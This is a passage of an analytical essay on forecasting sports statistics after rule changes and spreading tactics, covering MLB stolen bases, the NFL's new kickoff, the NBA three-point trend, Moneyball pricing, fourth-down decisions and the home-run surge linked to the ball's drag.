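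Since then attempts have levelled off while the success rate has kept falling, so stealing a base must have become harder. RotoWire attributes this to changes in personnel, coaching and strategy. Some of these changes began before the first game under the new rules. In *With new rules, stolen bases are up this spring* (2023), the San Francisco Giants' manager, Gabe Kapler, said the team was practising throws from the catcher to first base because they were one of the few ways left to control runners.

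Pitchers also had to decide when to use their two disengagements. According to MLB.com's *Stolen bases & rule changes*, runners on first stole about once every 68 pitches before any disengagement, once every 17 after one, and once every 10 after two. Some of that gap exists because pitchers throw over mainly to runners who look likely to steal. The gap still gives pitchers a reason to save their throws, and a runner can benefit from the limit before the pitcher reaches it.

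The gains were uneven. Ronald Acuña Jr. of Atlanta went from 29 steals to 73 and Nico Hoerner of the Chicago Cubs from 20 to 43, while Steven Kwan of Cleveland went from 19 to 21. These totals partly reflect playing time, and MLB.com chose players whom the rules had helped most. But even Zola's largest adjustment, three steals, was far too small for some of them, and a uniform 25% increase is too much for a player who wouldn't try to steal anyway.

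More base stealing made little difference to how many games teams won. By the break-even calculation, the change between 2022 and 2023 was worth about seven runs per team over a 162-game season. Paine, in *2023 Was the Year of Stolen Bases in MLB*, called the effect of steals on winning "mixed at best". Ignoring the new rules would therefore have hurt forecasts of steals but made little difference to forecasts of team wins.

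### Why the 2023 accuracy rankings don't settle who was right to adjust

FantasyPros, a fantasy sports site, ranked the public projection systems on their 2023 forecasts. For steals, a version of Szymborski's ZiPS came first and Cohen's system, ATC, came second. Carty's two systems were sixth and seventh. Davenport, who had raised attempts by 25%, came last of 16.

The ranking is not enough to conclude that Davenport's adjustment was a mistake. For each player, FantasyPros calculates how many standard deviations a system's error per at-bat is above or below the average error of all systems, then averages those scores across players. Davenport's score was 0.64, so his errors on steals were typically well above average. But this method removes any error the systems have in common, so the scores would have been the same if every system had been twice as far off.

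The systems also differ in many ways besides how they treat the rules. Each makes its own estimate of how often a player will reach base and how well his running last year predicts his running this year. Davenport's 25% increase moved his forecasts towards the actual rise of 32%, so removing it would probably have made them worse. He more likely finished last because of another part of his model.

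It is also hard to know which forecasts included an adjustment, and when it was added. In FanGraphs' *2023 Projection Showdown*, Podhorzer compared the steals forecasts of Carty's THE BAT X with those of Steamer, another public system. A reader pointed out in the comments that Carty had described the January version as preliminary and not yet adjusted for the new rules.

When Podhorzer returned to the comparison on FanGraphs after the season, he warned that readers could learn little from it, because steals had risen so much that a typical forecast was bound to be low. The results fit that warning: among the players on whom the two systems disagreed most, eight cases had a winner, and the higher forecast was closer in six of them. A system could do well by forecasting many steals for reasons unrelated to the rule changes.

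None of these rankings measures the value of an adjustment. To do that, a forecaster would have to run the same system with and without the adjustment and compare both versions with the results.

### The new kickoff

In American football, one team kicks the ball to the other at the start of each half and after most scores. The receiving team can return the kick by catching the ball and running with it, or in some cases take a touchback and start its attack from a fixed spot. That starting position is counted in yards from the team's own goal line, so starting at the 30 is better than starting at the 25.

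By 2023 most kickers could put the ball in or beyond the end zone, the area behind the goal line, and the receiving team would start at the 25-yard line. Teams returned only 21.8% of kickoffs, the lowest rate in NFL history. The league wanted more returns, but under the old rules they caused many injuries because players collided at full speed after a long run.

The 2024 rule borrowed from the XFL, a smaller professional league. The tacklers and blockers line up close together, and they can't move until the ball lands or someone catches it. CBS Sports' *New NFL kickoff rule* (2024) sets out what happens next, which depends on where the ball comes down:

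- **In the landing zone**, from the goal line to the 20, the receiving team must return it. If the ball bounces into the end zone and the receiving team downs it there, the attack starts at the 20.
- **In or beyond the end zone**, a touchback puts the attack at the 30.
- **Short of the landing zone**, the attack starts at the 40.

The kicking team therefore largely decides whether there will be a return.

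### What field position is worth

Football analysts measure field position in expected points, the average number of points the attacking team will score minus what its opponent is likely to score when it gets the ball back. The idea goes back to a paper by Virgil Carter and Robert Machol. Their estimates, reproduced in *Passes and Patterns* (2018), rise by about 0.07 points for each yard closer to the opponent's goal. The modern estimates in nfelo's *What are Expected Points Added (EPA) in the NFL* (2021) rise at about the same rate, from 0.70 points for a team starting at its own 20 to 2.06 for a team at its own 40.

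McLaughlin (2024), in *The NFL's New Kickoff Rule Looks Set to Boost Offense*, got a much smaller number from drives (a drive is one team's spell with the ball) that followed kickoffs in 2021–23. Five yards added about 0.10 points, or 0.02 a yard. McLaughlin counted only what the team scored on that drive, whereas expected points also include the poor position an opponent inherits after a punt.

The choice between the two figures affects how much is at stake but not which option is better. If each yard is worth the same amount, a kicking team should prefer a return whenever

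average start after a return < touchback spot

because the value per yard cancels from both sides. The averages for 2023 come from SumerSports (2024), and those for the two later seasons from NFL Football Operations (2025), the league's own department. The 2025 average covers only the first four weeks.

| Season | Touchback spot | Average start after a return | Yards gained by forcing a return | Kickoffs returned |
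|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25 | 27.2 | −2.2 | 21.8% |
| 2024 | 30 | 28.8 | 1.2 | 32.8% |
| 2025 | 35 | 28.7 | 6.3 | 74.5% |

In 2024, forcing a return instead of kicking a touchback saved the kicking team a little over one yard, worth 0.08 points at 0.07 points per yard. Several things could cancel a gain that small. A kick that fell short gave the receiving team the ball at the 40, and a kicker who did this more than about 11% of the time (1.2 / (40 − 28.8)) would have been better off taking touchbacks. Seven of the season's 919 returns also went for touchdowns. If the 28.8 average start leaves those out, they reduce the gain by roughly 0.04 points per return, or half. PFF's *NFL kickoffs are evolving as returns surged in 2025* puts the average start for 2024 at exactly 30.0, which would mean there was no gain.

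### The forecasts for 2024

The league published its expectations in NFL Football Operations' *What Stats Suggest About the NFL's New Kickoff* (April 2024). Special teams coaches, who run kicking plays, estimated that teams would return 50–60% of kickoffs. Rich McKay, who chaired the league's competition committee, told CBS Sports that the figure could have reached 85–90% with the touchback at the 35-yard line, but that the league had chosen the 30 for the first year.

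The August preseason seemed to support a high number. Teams returned 70.5% of 420 kickoffs, according to NFL Football Operations' *How the New Dynamic Kickoff Performed in the 2024 Preseason* (2024). But preseason results don't count in the standings, and coaches wanted their players to practise the new play.

The 33rd Team's *The Impact of the NFL's New Kickoff Rule* (2024) considered the incentives and reached a different conclusion. In early August, it predicted many returns in the preseason and then many touchbacks once games counted. It argued that a touchback would give up little more than a yard on average, and that conceding one "will not get a special teams coordinator fired", while a return touchdown that lost a game might. It expected the league to respond by moving the touchback to the 35, which the owners did the following spring.

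The XFL data showed why coaches might worry. When a kick landed between the 1- and 5-yard lines, the median start was the 26, but the mean was 28.7 because six returns went past midfield. The kicking team would usually do clearly better than with a touchback, but occasionally it would do very badly. Coaches have long been cautious about this play. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) describes a study by Urschel and Zhuang of the 2009 season, which examined surprise short kicks and the choice between touchbacks and returns, and found coaches too conservative.

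Teams returned 33% of kickoffs in the first week of the 2024 season and 32.8% over the whole season. Based on the first week's results, SumerSports advised teams to kick the ball to the back of the end zone if they could. According to NFL Football Operations' *How did NFL kickoff units approach the 2024 Dynamic Kickoff* (2025), the Houston Texans and Washington Commanders each put 60% of their kicks in the landing zone, while the Indianapolis Colts put 92% in the end zone. One would expect such wide disagreement when neither option is clearly better.

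The trials were a good guide to how far returns would go. After a return, the average drive started at the 29.1-yard line in the XFL, 28.0 in the preseason and 28.8 in the regular season. The trials were a poor guide to how often teams would force a return (97% in the XFL, 70.5% in the preseason and 32.8% in the regular season), because the XFL placed touchbacks at the 35 and preseason coaches were not trying to win.

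### What another five yards did

For 2025 the league moved the touchback to the 35-yard line. McKay argued that the larger gap between that spot and the average return would persuade coaches to kick short, and ESPN's *NFL competition committee pitches making dynamic kickoff permanent* reports a forecast that teams would return 60–70% of kickoffs. This time the forecast was too low. Teams returned more than three-quarters of kickoffs in the first week (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) and 74.5% over the season (NBC Sports, *NFL had 74.5 percent of kickoffs returned in 2025*).

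Forcing a return now saved 6.3 yards, or more than 0.4 points, per kick. By the same calculation as before, a kicker could fall short on more than half of his attempts and still do better than with a touchback. Darren Rizzi, a coach who helped design the play, told the Atlanta Falcons' website that only 16% of the 2024 returns had got past the 34. Even a coach who cared only about avoiding embarrassment could therefore see that forcing a return would usually beat a touchback.

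Moving the touchback from the 30 to the 35 had a greater effect than the league expected. McKay's figures before the 2024 season implied that it would raise the return rate by about 30 percentage points, but the actual difference was 42. The Los Angeles Rams were an exception, with opponents returning only 42.9% of their kicks. PFF found this puzzling because the Rams were the best team at stopping returns.

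With a return now the normal outcome, both sides changed how they played kickoffs. Kickers turned to low, bouncing kicks that are difficult to catch, and PFF measured the average time in the air for kicks landing inside the 10 at 3.48 seconds, down from 3.98 in 2023. Returning teams used two blockers against one tackler on 56.4% of returns, up from 42.8%. Returns of 40 yards or more rose by a third, but the number of returns more than doubled, so each one was less likely to go that far. Teams also punted 137 fewer times than in 2024, so forecasts of statistics other than kickoffs needed correcting too.

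### Working out a response in advance

The two cases suggest that a forecast of how teams will respond to a rule should start with who gets to choose. On kickoffs, the kicking team's coach mainly decides, so the returners' skill matters much less than it seems to. On steals, the runner and his manager decide, and the pitcher chooses how to use his two throws.

The next step is to work out what each option is worth to that person, and trials are most useful for this. A trial league can show what happens when someone makes a given choice, even if the people in it had different reasons for choosing. How often people there make each choice is a useful guide only if their incentives were the same. The minor leagues met that condition reasonably well for steals, since a manager there faces much the same trade-off between a base gained and an out lost, but the NFL preseason didn't meet it for kickoffs.

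The forecaster then finds the threshold at which the better option changes and checks how many decisions lie close to it. Many potential steals lay just below the 71% threshold, so a small improvement increased attempts by a third. The ban on infield shifts barely changed hitters' choices because swinging for home runs was still by far the better option.

On kickoffs, all teams faced the same touchback spot, so nearly every decision was about equally close to the threshold. A forecaster who did this calculation in August 2024 should have given a very wide range for the return rate, perhaps 25% to 65%, and been much more confident about the rate with a touchback at the 35. This is easier to say in hindsight, but The 33rd Team and SumerSports both used the same reasoning at the time, and SumerSports noted that a touchback at the 35 might change its advice.

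The calculation assumes that coaches maximise points, but they also want to keep their jobs. That concern outweighed a gain of one yard for most teams in 2024, but not a gain of six yards in 2025. Nobody has measured how large a gain between those two is needed to change teams' choices. The first week of real games is a good guide to how teams will respond, since its return rate was within about a percentage point of the full-season rate in both years.

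## Extending a trend that tactics drive: the three-point shot and copied advantages

A rule change makes every team at the same time reconsider how it plays, while a tactic spreads gradually as players and coaches notice that it works. Forecasters have little to go on except the tactic's past growth. The three-point shot in the NBA is the best-recorded case. The average team took 2.8 threes a game in 1979-80 and 37.6 in 2024-25, and the league changed the line's distance for only three of those 46 seasons.

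### From 1979-80 to the latest season

The NBA introduced the three-point line in 1979-80. A shot made from behind it counts for three points instead of two. The second column below gives the average number of three-point attempts per team per game, calculated by dividing the season averages in The New Leaf Journal (2025) by the number of games. The last column gives the highest share of shots that any team took from three that season.

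| Season | Attempts per team per game | Threes as share of all shots | Highest team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979-80 | 2.8 | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| 1993-94 | 9.9 | 11.7% | 19.1% |
| 1994-95 (shorter line) | 15.3 | 18.8% | 26.7% |
| 1996-97 (shorter line) | 16.8 | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| 1997-98 | 12.7 | 15.9% | 25.6% |
| 2006-07 | 16.9 | 21.3% | 29.0% |
| 2012-13 | 20.0 | 24.3% | 35.4% |
| 2018-19 | 32.0 | 35.9% | 51.9% |
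| 2023-24 | 35.1 | 39.5% | 47.1% |
| 2024-25 (to 4 January) | 37.6 | 42.3% | 55.3% |

The league shortened the line slightly for the three seasons from 1994-95 to 1996-97. Attempts jumped 55% in the first year and fell 24% when the old line came back. In the four seasons before the change they had been growing by about 0.8 a game each year. Continuing at that pace would have brought them to 13.2 in 1997-98, and the actual figure was 12.7, so the shorter line seems to have left no lasting habit behind. Someone who knew the reason for the jump could have gone back to the old curve and been nearly right. (International basketball moved its own line in 2010.)

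The later surge happened without a change to the three-point line. Attempts stayed at about 18 a game from 2007-08 to 2010-11, as the Star Tribune's *Bombs away* shows, and then rose every year until they reached 32 in 2018-19. *The Anatomy of the Three-Point Shot* (2016) found that the only comparable increase on record was the one in 1995.

### What a three is worth

Over the past decade, players have made about 36% of their threes, so each attempt has been worth an average of 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 points. A two-point shot has to go in 54% of the time to match that, because 2 × 0.54 = 1.08. In general, a two is worth as much as a three when its success rate is one and a half times as high.

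Shots near the basket can be worth as much as an average three, but most other two-point shots are worth less. *On Optimal Offensive Strategies in Basketball* (2015) quotes league figures for one season in which players made 39.4% of their two-point shots from outside the area right under the basket. Those shots were worth 0.79 points each, so replacing one with an average three gained 0.29 points. Corner threes are worth even more because the line is closer there. *The Anatomy of Corner 3s in the NBA* (2021) puts them at 1.14 points each, compared with 0.9 for a 20-foot two.

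The arithmetic is simple, but teams took about thirty years to act on it, perhaps partly because coaches notice misses more easily than averages. The 2015 paper quotes the analyst Alex Rucker, who says that coaches asked to choose between a 28% three and a 42% mid-range shot pick the mid-range shot, even though both average 0.84 points per attempt.

The most striking evidence of a mistake comes from shots taken within a step or so of the line. *The Anatomy of the Three-Point Shot* compared attempts from just inside the arc with those from just outside and found statistically identical success rates. A player who stepped back a foot could therefore expect 50% more points per shot with no loss of accuracy. By 2015 teams had largely noticed, and the same comparison shows a clear bias towards shots from just outside.

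That last finding matters to a forecaster because three-point attempts can grow this way only until teams run out of long twos to replace.

### Why the gain should shrink

The 1.08 figure is an average over the threes that teams take. Whether to take one more depends on the value of that extra three, which will usually be lower because players take their best openings first and defenders pay more attention to whatever hurts them most.

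*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) gives the condition for a team's best mix of plays. Let p be the share of possessions a team spends on a play, and f(p) the average points the play yields at that share. The play contributes p × f(p) in total, and the derivative of that product is the gain from using the play slightly more. The mix is best when this derivative is the same for every play. If it is higher for threes than for twos, the team should shoot more threes, regardless of which shot averages more points.

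Suppose, as an invented example, that a team's twos are always worth 1.00 points and its threes are worth an average of 1.28 − 0.5s, where s is the share of its shots taken from three. The marginal three is then worth 1.28 − s. When s is 28%, the marginal three is worth 1.00 points, the same as a two, while the average three is worth 1.14.

| Share of threes | Average three | Marginal three | Points per shot overall |
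|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.28 | 1.000 |
| 28% | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.039 |
| 40% | 1.08 | 0.88 | 1.032 |
| 56% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.000 |

At a share of 40%, the average three still beats the average two by 0.08 points, so by the simple argument the team should take more threes. But each additional one lowers its score. At 56% the average three and the average two are worth the same, and the team scores what it would with no threes. The curve is also rather flat near its top. With 89 shots a game, going from 28% to 40% lowers the score by only about two-thirds of a point a game, which a coach would struggle to detect over a season.

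Players may well settle on the wrong share of threes. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* describes research on the "matching law" from psychology, under which people divide their choices in proportion to the rewards each has given them. For shooting, the law predicts that threes' share of attempts will equal their share of the points scored from twos and threes, and NBA players' habits seem to fit it closely. But when those shares are equal, both kinds of shot average the same number of points, so players following the law in the example would go all the way to 56% threes.

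The league's average points per attempt have become roughly equal for twos and threes. In February 2025, two-pointers made up 49% of all scoring and were on course to finish a season below half for the first time, according to Newsday (2025). Teams scored about 114 points a game that season, so twos brought in about 56 points from about 51 attempts, or 1.09 points each, while threes were worth 1.08. This doesn't prove that teams shoot too many threes, because the value of a two isn't fixed as it is in the example. Threes draw defenders away from the basket, which makes close shots easier, and teams have stopped taking many of their worst twos, which raises the average of the rest.

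Three-point accuracy has held up better than the theory might suggest. Players made 35.8% of their threes in 2006-07, at 16.9 attempts a game, and The Ringer's *Missed 3s Are Taking Over the NBA* (2025) reports that they were still making just under 36% when attempts reached 37.5. Either the extra shots were as easy as the old ones, or shooters improved about as fast as the shots got harder. I think the second is more likely, because many big men who never used to shoot from distance now practise it, but we can't tell which from the averages.

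Defences did respond, and CHGO traces one response to the 2014 playoffs, when the Dallas Mavericks took the eventual champions, San Antonio, to a seventh game by "switching" everything. When one attacker blocks a defender's path to free a teammate, the two defenders trade opponents so that nobody is left open. This sometimes leaves a slow defender guarding a quick scorer, but Dallas accepted that to disrupt the passing that produced open threes.

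*On Optimal Offensive Strategies in Basketball* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion with a game-theory model. Depending on the combination of payoffs, the stable outcome can be an offence built mostly on threes or one built mostly on twos.

*Efficient Frontier Optimization of NBA Shot Selection Using Markov Reward Processes* (2026) examines whether teams now shoot too many threes, and lists factors that the expected-value argument omits, including game-to-game variance. A 36% three and a 54% two have the same mean, but the variance of a single shot is 2.07 for the three and 0.99 for the two. Over 38 shots, the standard deviation of the points scored is 8.9 for threes and 6.1 for twos. The extra variance should help an underdog and hurt a favourite, so the best share of threes differs between teams even if they shoot equally well.

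### Extending the line from 2019

Suppose a forecaster in the summer of 2019 fits a straight line to three-point attempts per team per game over the seven seasons from 2012-13, when the surge was beginning, to 2018-19. The line rises by 1.99 attempts each season and is never off by more than about 1.1 in those seven seasons. The table compares its forecasts with what happened.

| Season | Straight line | Constant growth rate | Actual |
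|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-20 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 34.1 |
| 2020-21 | 35.1 | 36.8 | 34.6 |
| 2021-22 | 37.1 | 39.8 | 35.2 |
| 2022-23 | 39.1 | 43.0 | 34.2 |
| 2023-24 | 41.1 | 46.5 | 35.1 |
| 2024-25 | 43.0 | 50.3 | 37.6 |

The line forecast attempts well for two seasons, then ran too high. It was about 6 attempts a game too high in 2023-24, an error of 17%, and 5.4 too high in 2024-25. For 2025-26, the latest full season, it gives 45.0 attempts a game, or 3,693 over the season. Statitudes' *2025-26 Mega Statistical Recap* lists nine teams that set franchise records for attempts that year. The highest of these totals, Golden State's 3,616, was still below the line's forecast for an average team.

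Both outcomes fell below the 95% intervals calculated from the scatter of the seven seasons around the line, which run from 37.2 to 44.9 for 2023-24 and from 38.9 to 47.2 for 2024-25. These intervals allow for noise around a straight line but assume that the trend stays straight.

The third column instead assumes constant growth of 8.2% a year. This curve fits the seven seasons better than the straight line does, with less than half the squared error, but its forecasts are much worse. They are 11 attempts too high in 2023-24 and nearly 13 too high in 2024-25.

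The starting season mattered even more. A line fitted from 2007-08, which includes the four flat seasons, rises by only 1.25 attempts a year. It forecasts 35.3 for 2023-24 and 36.6 for 2024-25, each within about one attempt of the actual figure. That accuracy was mostly luck. The same line gives 29.1 for 2018-19, when the actual figure was 32.0, and few people would have chosen it at the time.

Simply assuming that attempts would stay at 32.0 gives an error of 3.1 in 2023-24, half that of the fitted line. In 2024-25, the two errors are about the same.

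Three-point attempts per game depend on how many shots teams take and what share of them are threes, and most of the forecast's error came from the share. Between 2012-13 and 2018-19, total shots rose from about 82 to 89 a game, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth in threes. Total shots then stopped rising, which explains part of the error. But a line fitted to the share alone would also have been too high, at 45.3% for 2023-24 against an actual 39.5%.

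### Could anyone have foreseen the pause or the second rise?

There were reasons in 2019 to expect some slowing. The theory of shot allocation predicted it, but not when it would happen. The fitted line also implied that the average team would take about 45% of its shots from three by 2023-24, a share no team had reached before the Houston Rockets did in 2016-17. Houston, the league leader, was itself levelling off, taking 50.2% of its shots from three in 2017-18, 51.9% the next year and 50.1% the year after.

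A forecaster could have learned from a check of this kind to bend the curve downwards, but not when. The opposite view, that the boom would continue, was at least as reasonable. The Ringer's *The 3-Point Boom Is Far From Over* (2019) appeared in the final season of the fitting window, and its title eventually proved right. The Universe of Discourse (2026), a blog that had forecast a new era of more threes about ten years earlier, judged that forecast "basically right" in July 2026. A forecast of the trend's direction can still prove right after a four-year pause that makes a forecast of its level badly wrong.

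The second rise was harder to see coming. Attempts went from 35.1 to 37.6 in 2024-25, which The Ringer called one of the biggest yearly increases in history. One clue was that Boston had just won the 2023-24 title while taking the highest share of threes in the league, and rivals tend to copy champions. According to The New Leaf Journal, the only other champions to lead the league in threes, by number or by share, were the Houston teams of 1994 and 1995. But Boston contributed only about a tenth of the league's increase. The rest came from the other 29 teams, whose plans nobody could have predicted from past averages.

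A widening gap between the leader and the rest was the early signal in Babe Ruth's case, but it would have been little help in forecasting three-point shooting. Before the surge, the gap between the leading team and the league average was widest in 2002-03, when Boston took 33.1% of its shots from three and the league took 18.2%, but the surge was still a decade away. In 2023-24, just before the second rise, the gap was among the narrowest in years.

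The earlier pause is more instructive. Three-point attempts were flat for the four seasons up to 2010-11, and a forecaster could have concluded that they would stay at 18 a game. A forecaster in 2024 who remembered this would have been slower to conclude that 35 was the limit. In 2019, a reasonable forecast for 2023-24 was probably a range from 32 (no further growth) to 41 (no slowdown), with the middle most likely. The actual figure fell in the lower half of that range.

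Boston has since shifted toward two-point jump shots, which had risen from 9.5 to 15.8 a game early in the 2025-26 season, The Ringer (2025) reported. Most of the increase came from Jaylen Brown, who was taking more than twice as many as the year before and making them at his best rate ever. When defenders concentrate on guarding the arc, the shots they concede can become good ones again. But one player's good start isn't much evidence, and the nine franchise records from that season are evidence to the contrary.

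### A relation that stopped holding

Extrapolation can also fail when a model links one statistic to another. Sports Illustrated's *The Four Stats That Will Define the 2026–27 NBA Season* (2026) describes how the three-point boom reduced offensive rebounds, the missed shots that the shooting team recovers. Players behind the three-point line are far from the basket, and sending them in for the rebound leaves their team open to a fast counterattack. Most teams gave up on these rebounds, and the average stayed near 10 a game for a decade.

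A model fitted to that decade would have associated many threes with few offensive rebounds. In 2025-26, with threes still near their record level, it would have predicted 10 offensive rebounds, about 12% below the actual average of 11.4. Teams had reconsidered the trade. A recovered miss gives the offence another try, and a typical team missed 24 threes a game. *Efficient Frontier Optimization* calls this continuation value and lists it among the things that expected value omits. If rebounds keep rising, that is a reason for threes to rise too.

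The rebounding baseline became outdated even though no rule had changed and the three-point trend hadn't reversed, so a forecaster who monitored only three-pointers would have had no warning.

### How fast baseball copied "Moneyball"

Teams copy rivals at very different speeds. Baseball appears to be a fast case. In his 2003 book *Moneyball*, Michael Lewis described how the Oakland Athletics won many games on a small budget by hiring hitters who got on base often, a skill other teams paid too little for.

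*An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis* (Hakes and Sauer, 2006) tested this with data on players' performance and pay from 1999 to 2004. It compares two regressions. The first estimates how much a point of on-base percentage and a point of slugging (power hitting) each add to a team's winning record. The second estimates how much each adds to a hitter's salary. If teams pay for wins, the two skills should have the same relative weight in both.

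In the early seasons, a point of on-base percentage contributed about twice as much to winning as a point of slugging, yet salaries rewarded slugging more. In 2004, the first season after *Moneyball* was published, the salary reward for getting on base jumped and overtook the reward for slugging. This suggests that the advantage Oakland had exploited for years disappeared within about a year of the book's publication.

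Later studies disagree about whether teams made a lasting change in how they valued getting on base. Baseball Prospectus describes yearly regressions on the pay of free agents, players whose contracts have ended and who can sign with any team. From 1996 to 2002, on-base percentage significantly predicted their pay only in 1998. It did so again in 2003, 2004, 2005, 2007, 2010 and 2011, and had the expected sign in the other years, which supports a lasting change. But *Moneyball and the Baseball Players’ Labor Market*, by Holmes, Simmons and Berri, examined new free-agent contracts and found no long-term change. *A Replication and Cross-Validation of Hakes and Sauer* (Audette, 2020) reproduced the original result, but extending the model to newer seasons called its wider validity into question.

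Part of the disagreement comes from noise. Only a limited number of hitters sign new contracts each winter, and a player's on-base and slugging figures tend to rise together, so it is hard to separate their effects on salary with a regression. The 2004 jump is based on a single season. I put more weight on the run of significant years after 2003 than on the size of the effect in any one year, and I consider the speed of the correction uncertain.

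If the price did adjust, a team that copies late can do worse than one that never tried. *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market* followed the price of plate discipline (a hitter's skill at letting bad pitches go, which earns walks) over the ten years after the book. It argues that a general manager who buys the skill once everybody wants it may overpay, and that a rival who ignores the statistics may then have a temporary advantage. A forecaster who credits a team with extra wins for using "analytics" should therefore ask when the team started using them.

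### How slowly football copied the fourth-down result

In American football a team has four tries, called downs, to gain ten yards. On the fourth it usually either punts the ball far down the field or attempts a field goal, worth three points. If it tries for the remaining yards and fails, the opponent gets the ball at that spot.

In *It's Fourth Down and What Does the Bellman Equation Say?* (2002), the economist David Romer worked out when a team does better to go for it on fourth down than to kick. He assigned an expected-points value to having a first down at each point on the field. Each value depends on the values of the positions that may follow, so he solved for all of them together using dynamic programming. He then compared the value of kicking with the value of going for it, given the chance of success. Because teams rarely went for it on fourth down, he estimated that chance from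 third-down plays, though defences may not play the two downs alike.

Romer concluded that teams should be far more aggressive on fourth down. At midfield, going for it is better on average than kicking if a team needs five yards or fewer. Even on its own 10-yard line, where failure gives the opponent an easy chance to score, a team should go for it if it needs three yards or fewer.

The size of the gap shows up in a rough calculation with the expected-point values that nfelo publishes, extended at 0.07 points a yard. A team at midfield needs two yards. If it succeeds, its position is worth about 2.90 points. If it fails, the opponent has the ball at midfield, worth −2.76. A punt that leaves the opponent on its own 20 is worth −0.70. Trying is better whenever

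2.90 × p − 2.76 × (1 − p) > −0.70

which means a success probability p above 36%. NFL teams gain two yards more often than not.

The published version, *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer, 2006), described teams' choices as "systematic, clear-cut" departures from the ones that would win the most games. Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield* reports that most coaches had heard of the work and that Bill Belichick, the most successful coach of the period, admitted reading the paper. Yet teams routinely punted on short fourth downs for years afterward, and conversion attempts rose steeply only from about 2018, some sixteen years after the working paper.

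Lewis offered an explanation in a 2006 piece for ESPN. He compared the football establishment's resistance with baseball's and, in a passage that Notre Dame Magazine quotes, called breaking with the pack on such a visible decision "a risky career move". Nobody blames the coach when a punt goes badly, but everyone sees who ordered a failed fourth-down try. The kickoff coaches of 2024 showed the same caution over a yard or so, but on fourth down more was at stake and the caution lasted longer.

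Hiring an unfashionable hitter exposes a general manager to less of this, because the result emerges over a season and a cheap contract that fails costs little. This probably explains some of the difference in speed, though researchers also measured prices in one case and behaviour on the field in the other.

### An edge over rivals and a league-wide trend

When other teams copy a tactic, they gradually reduce the advantage of the team that found it and raise the league average, both of which a forecaster might care about.

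In 2018-19 the Houston Rockets took 51.9% of their shots from three, against a league average of 35.9%. That was about 14.3 more threes a game than an average team would have taken. If each replaced a mid-range shot worth 0.79 points, it gained 0.29 points, for a total of 4.1 points a game. Three years later Utah had the highest share, 46.8% against a league average of 39.9%, and the same calculation gives an advantage of 1.8 points a game. Both estimates are generous, since some of the extra threes must have replaced better shots, but the shrinkage doesn't depend on that.

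Meanwhile, teams were taking more threes than ever. Even if every team scored more as a result, the average team would still win half its games, because each win is another team's loss.

Because rivals copy tactics that work, a forecaster in the summer of 2019 should have discounted Houston's shooting advantage when predicting its wins, and should have expected more threes across the league. The size of the discount depends on how fast rivals copy. In 2002-03, Boston took 33.1% of its shots from three, the highest share in the league, and the league average took 15 years to reach that level, in 2017-18. The league took only six years to reach Houston's 2014-15 share of 39.2%. But eight years after Houston's 46.2% in 2016-17, the league had still not matched it, so forecasters shouldn't assume that the delay will keep getting shorter.

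Shooting a lot of threes also did not guarantee an advantage. That 2002-03 Boston team ranked 24th of 29 in points scored per possession, and its most frequent three-point shooter, Antoine Walker, made 32.3%, worth 0.97 points a shot, so rivals that didn't copy Boston that year were not necessarily slow to adapt. The teams that copied later had better shooters. A leader can also pull away again when someone improves the method. By January 2025, Boston's three-point share was 13 percentage points above the average, almost as far ahead as Houston had been. New training methods could similarly reopen a gap between AI developers.

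## Detecting an unannounced change and re-using old data after a break

Baseball's home-run surge of 2015 to 2019 was harder to interpret than basketball's three-point boom, which anyone could follow by counting attempts. Home-run totals jumped in the middle of a season, and MLB had announced nothing that would explain it. Forecasters had to decide whether the jump was a structural break or chance, and then what to do with data from earlier seasons.

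### A ball that flew further

Teams hit 0.86 home runs per game in 2014, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2018). The rate began to climb after the All-Star Game in July 2015, and by 2017 it was 35% higher than before that game, according to Stanford News (2018). It dropped in 2018, then reached a record 1.39 in 2019.

Several changes could have produced the extra home runs, so counting home runs couldn't show which explanation was right. Many batters had started swinging upwards to hit more fly balls. The ball might also have become bouncier, the summers warmer, or the pitching different.

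In August 2017 MLB asked ten scientists, led by the physicist Alan Nathan, to find out why home runs had increased. They tested 444 balls from the 2012 to 2017 seasons, partly by firing them at a bat-like cylinder at 120 miles an hour, and found no substantial change in bounciness. In Statcast's tracking data, the share of balls hit at home-run speeds and angles had hardly changed. Warmer weather wasn't the reason either, since home runs had also increased in games played at the same temperature.

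The committee found that the ball's drag coefficient, which measures how strongly the air slows a ball of a given size and speed, had fallen. A fall of about 0.012 would have been enough to explain the whole surge in home runs. CBS Sports' *MLB reveals results of study* reports that laboratory tests and an analysis of Statcast data both put the fall at about 0.0153. Neither measurement uses home run counts, so a lucky season or a new batting style could not have produced the result.

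The scientists published this in May 2018, almost three years after the jump, and by then the ball was changing again. Drag rose in 2018 and home runs fell, even though batters were hitting the ball at better speeds and angles. Drag fell in 2019, and home runs per game rose 21.4%. FanGraphs' *The Home Run Committee’s Latest Report Isn’t the Final Word* quotes Nathan's estimate that lower drag caused about 60% of that rise and better hitting the other 40%. That means the ball added about 13 percentage points and the batters 8 or 9. A forecaster preparing for 2020 would have wanted the two figures separately, because batters will probably keep a better swing, while the ball's drag had reversed direction two years in a row.

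Seam height was part of the reason. Seams were about a thousandth of an inch lower on 2019 balls than on 2018 balls, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). The 2018 report had dismissed seam height as a cause, but its authors later said their equipment had been too imprecise to detect the effect. Baseball America's *Study Concludes Seam Height Changes Contributed To 2019 Home Run Spike* reports that even with better equipment, the committee could attribute only 35% of the fall in drag to seam height and could not explain the rest.

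Meredith Wills, an independent scientist who takes baseballs apart, told FanGraphs that the committee had published too little about its methods for others to check them. Wills had found smoother leather on the 2019 balls and attributed this to a series of small manufacturing improvements. The disagreement matters for predicting next year's ball, but it matters less for deciding whether home runs from 2018 and 2019 are comparable, because Wills also thought the newer ball was more aerodynamic.

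### The minor leagues as a comparison group

In 2019 Triple-A switched to the major-league ball, while the lower minor-league levels kept their cheaper ball. The Daily Herald's *Homers surge 58% at Triple-A with switch to big league ball* reports that home runs at Triple-A rose 58%, from 3,652 to 5,752, while those in the five full-season Class A leagues, two or more levels down, fell 6.6%, from 5,552 to 5,188.

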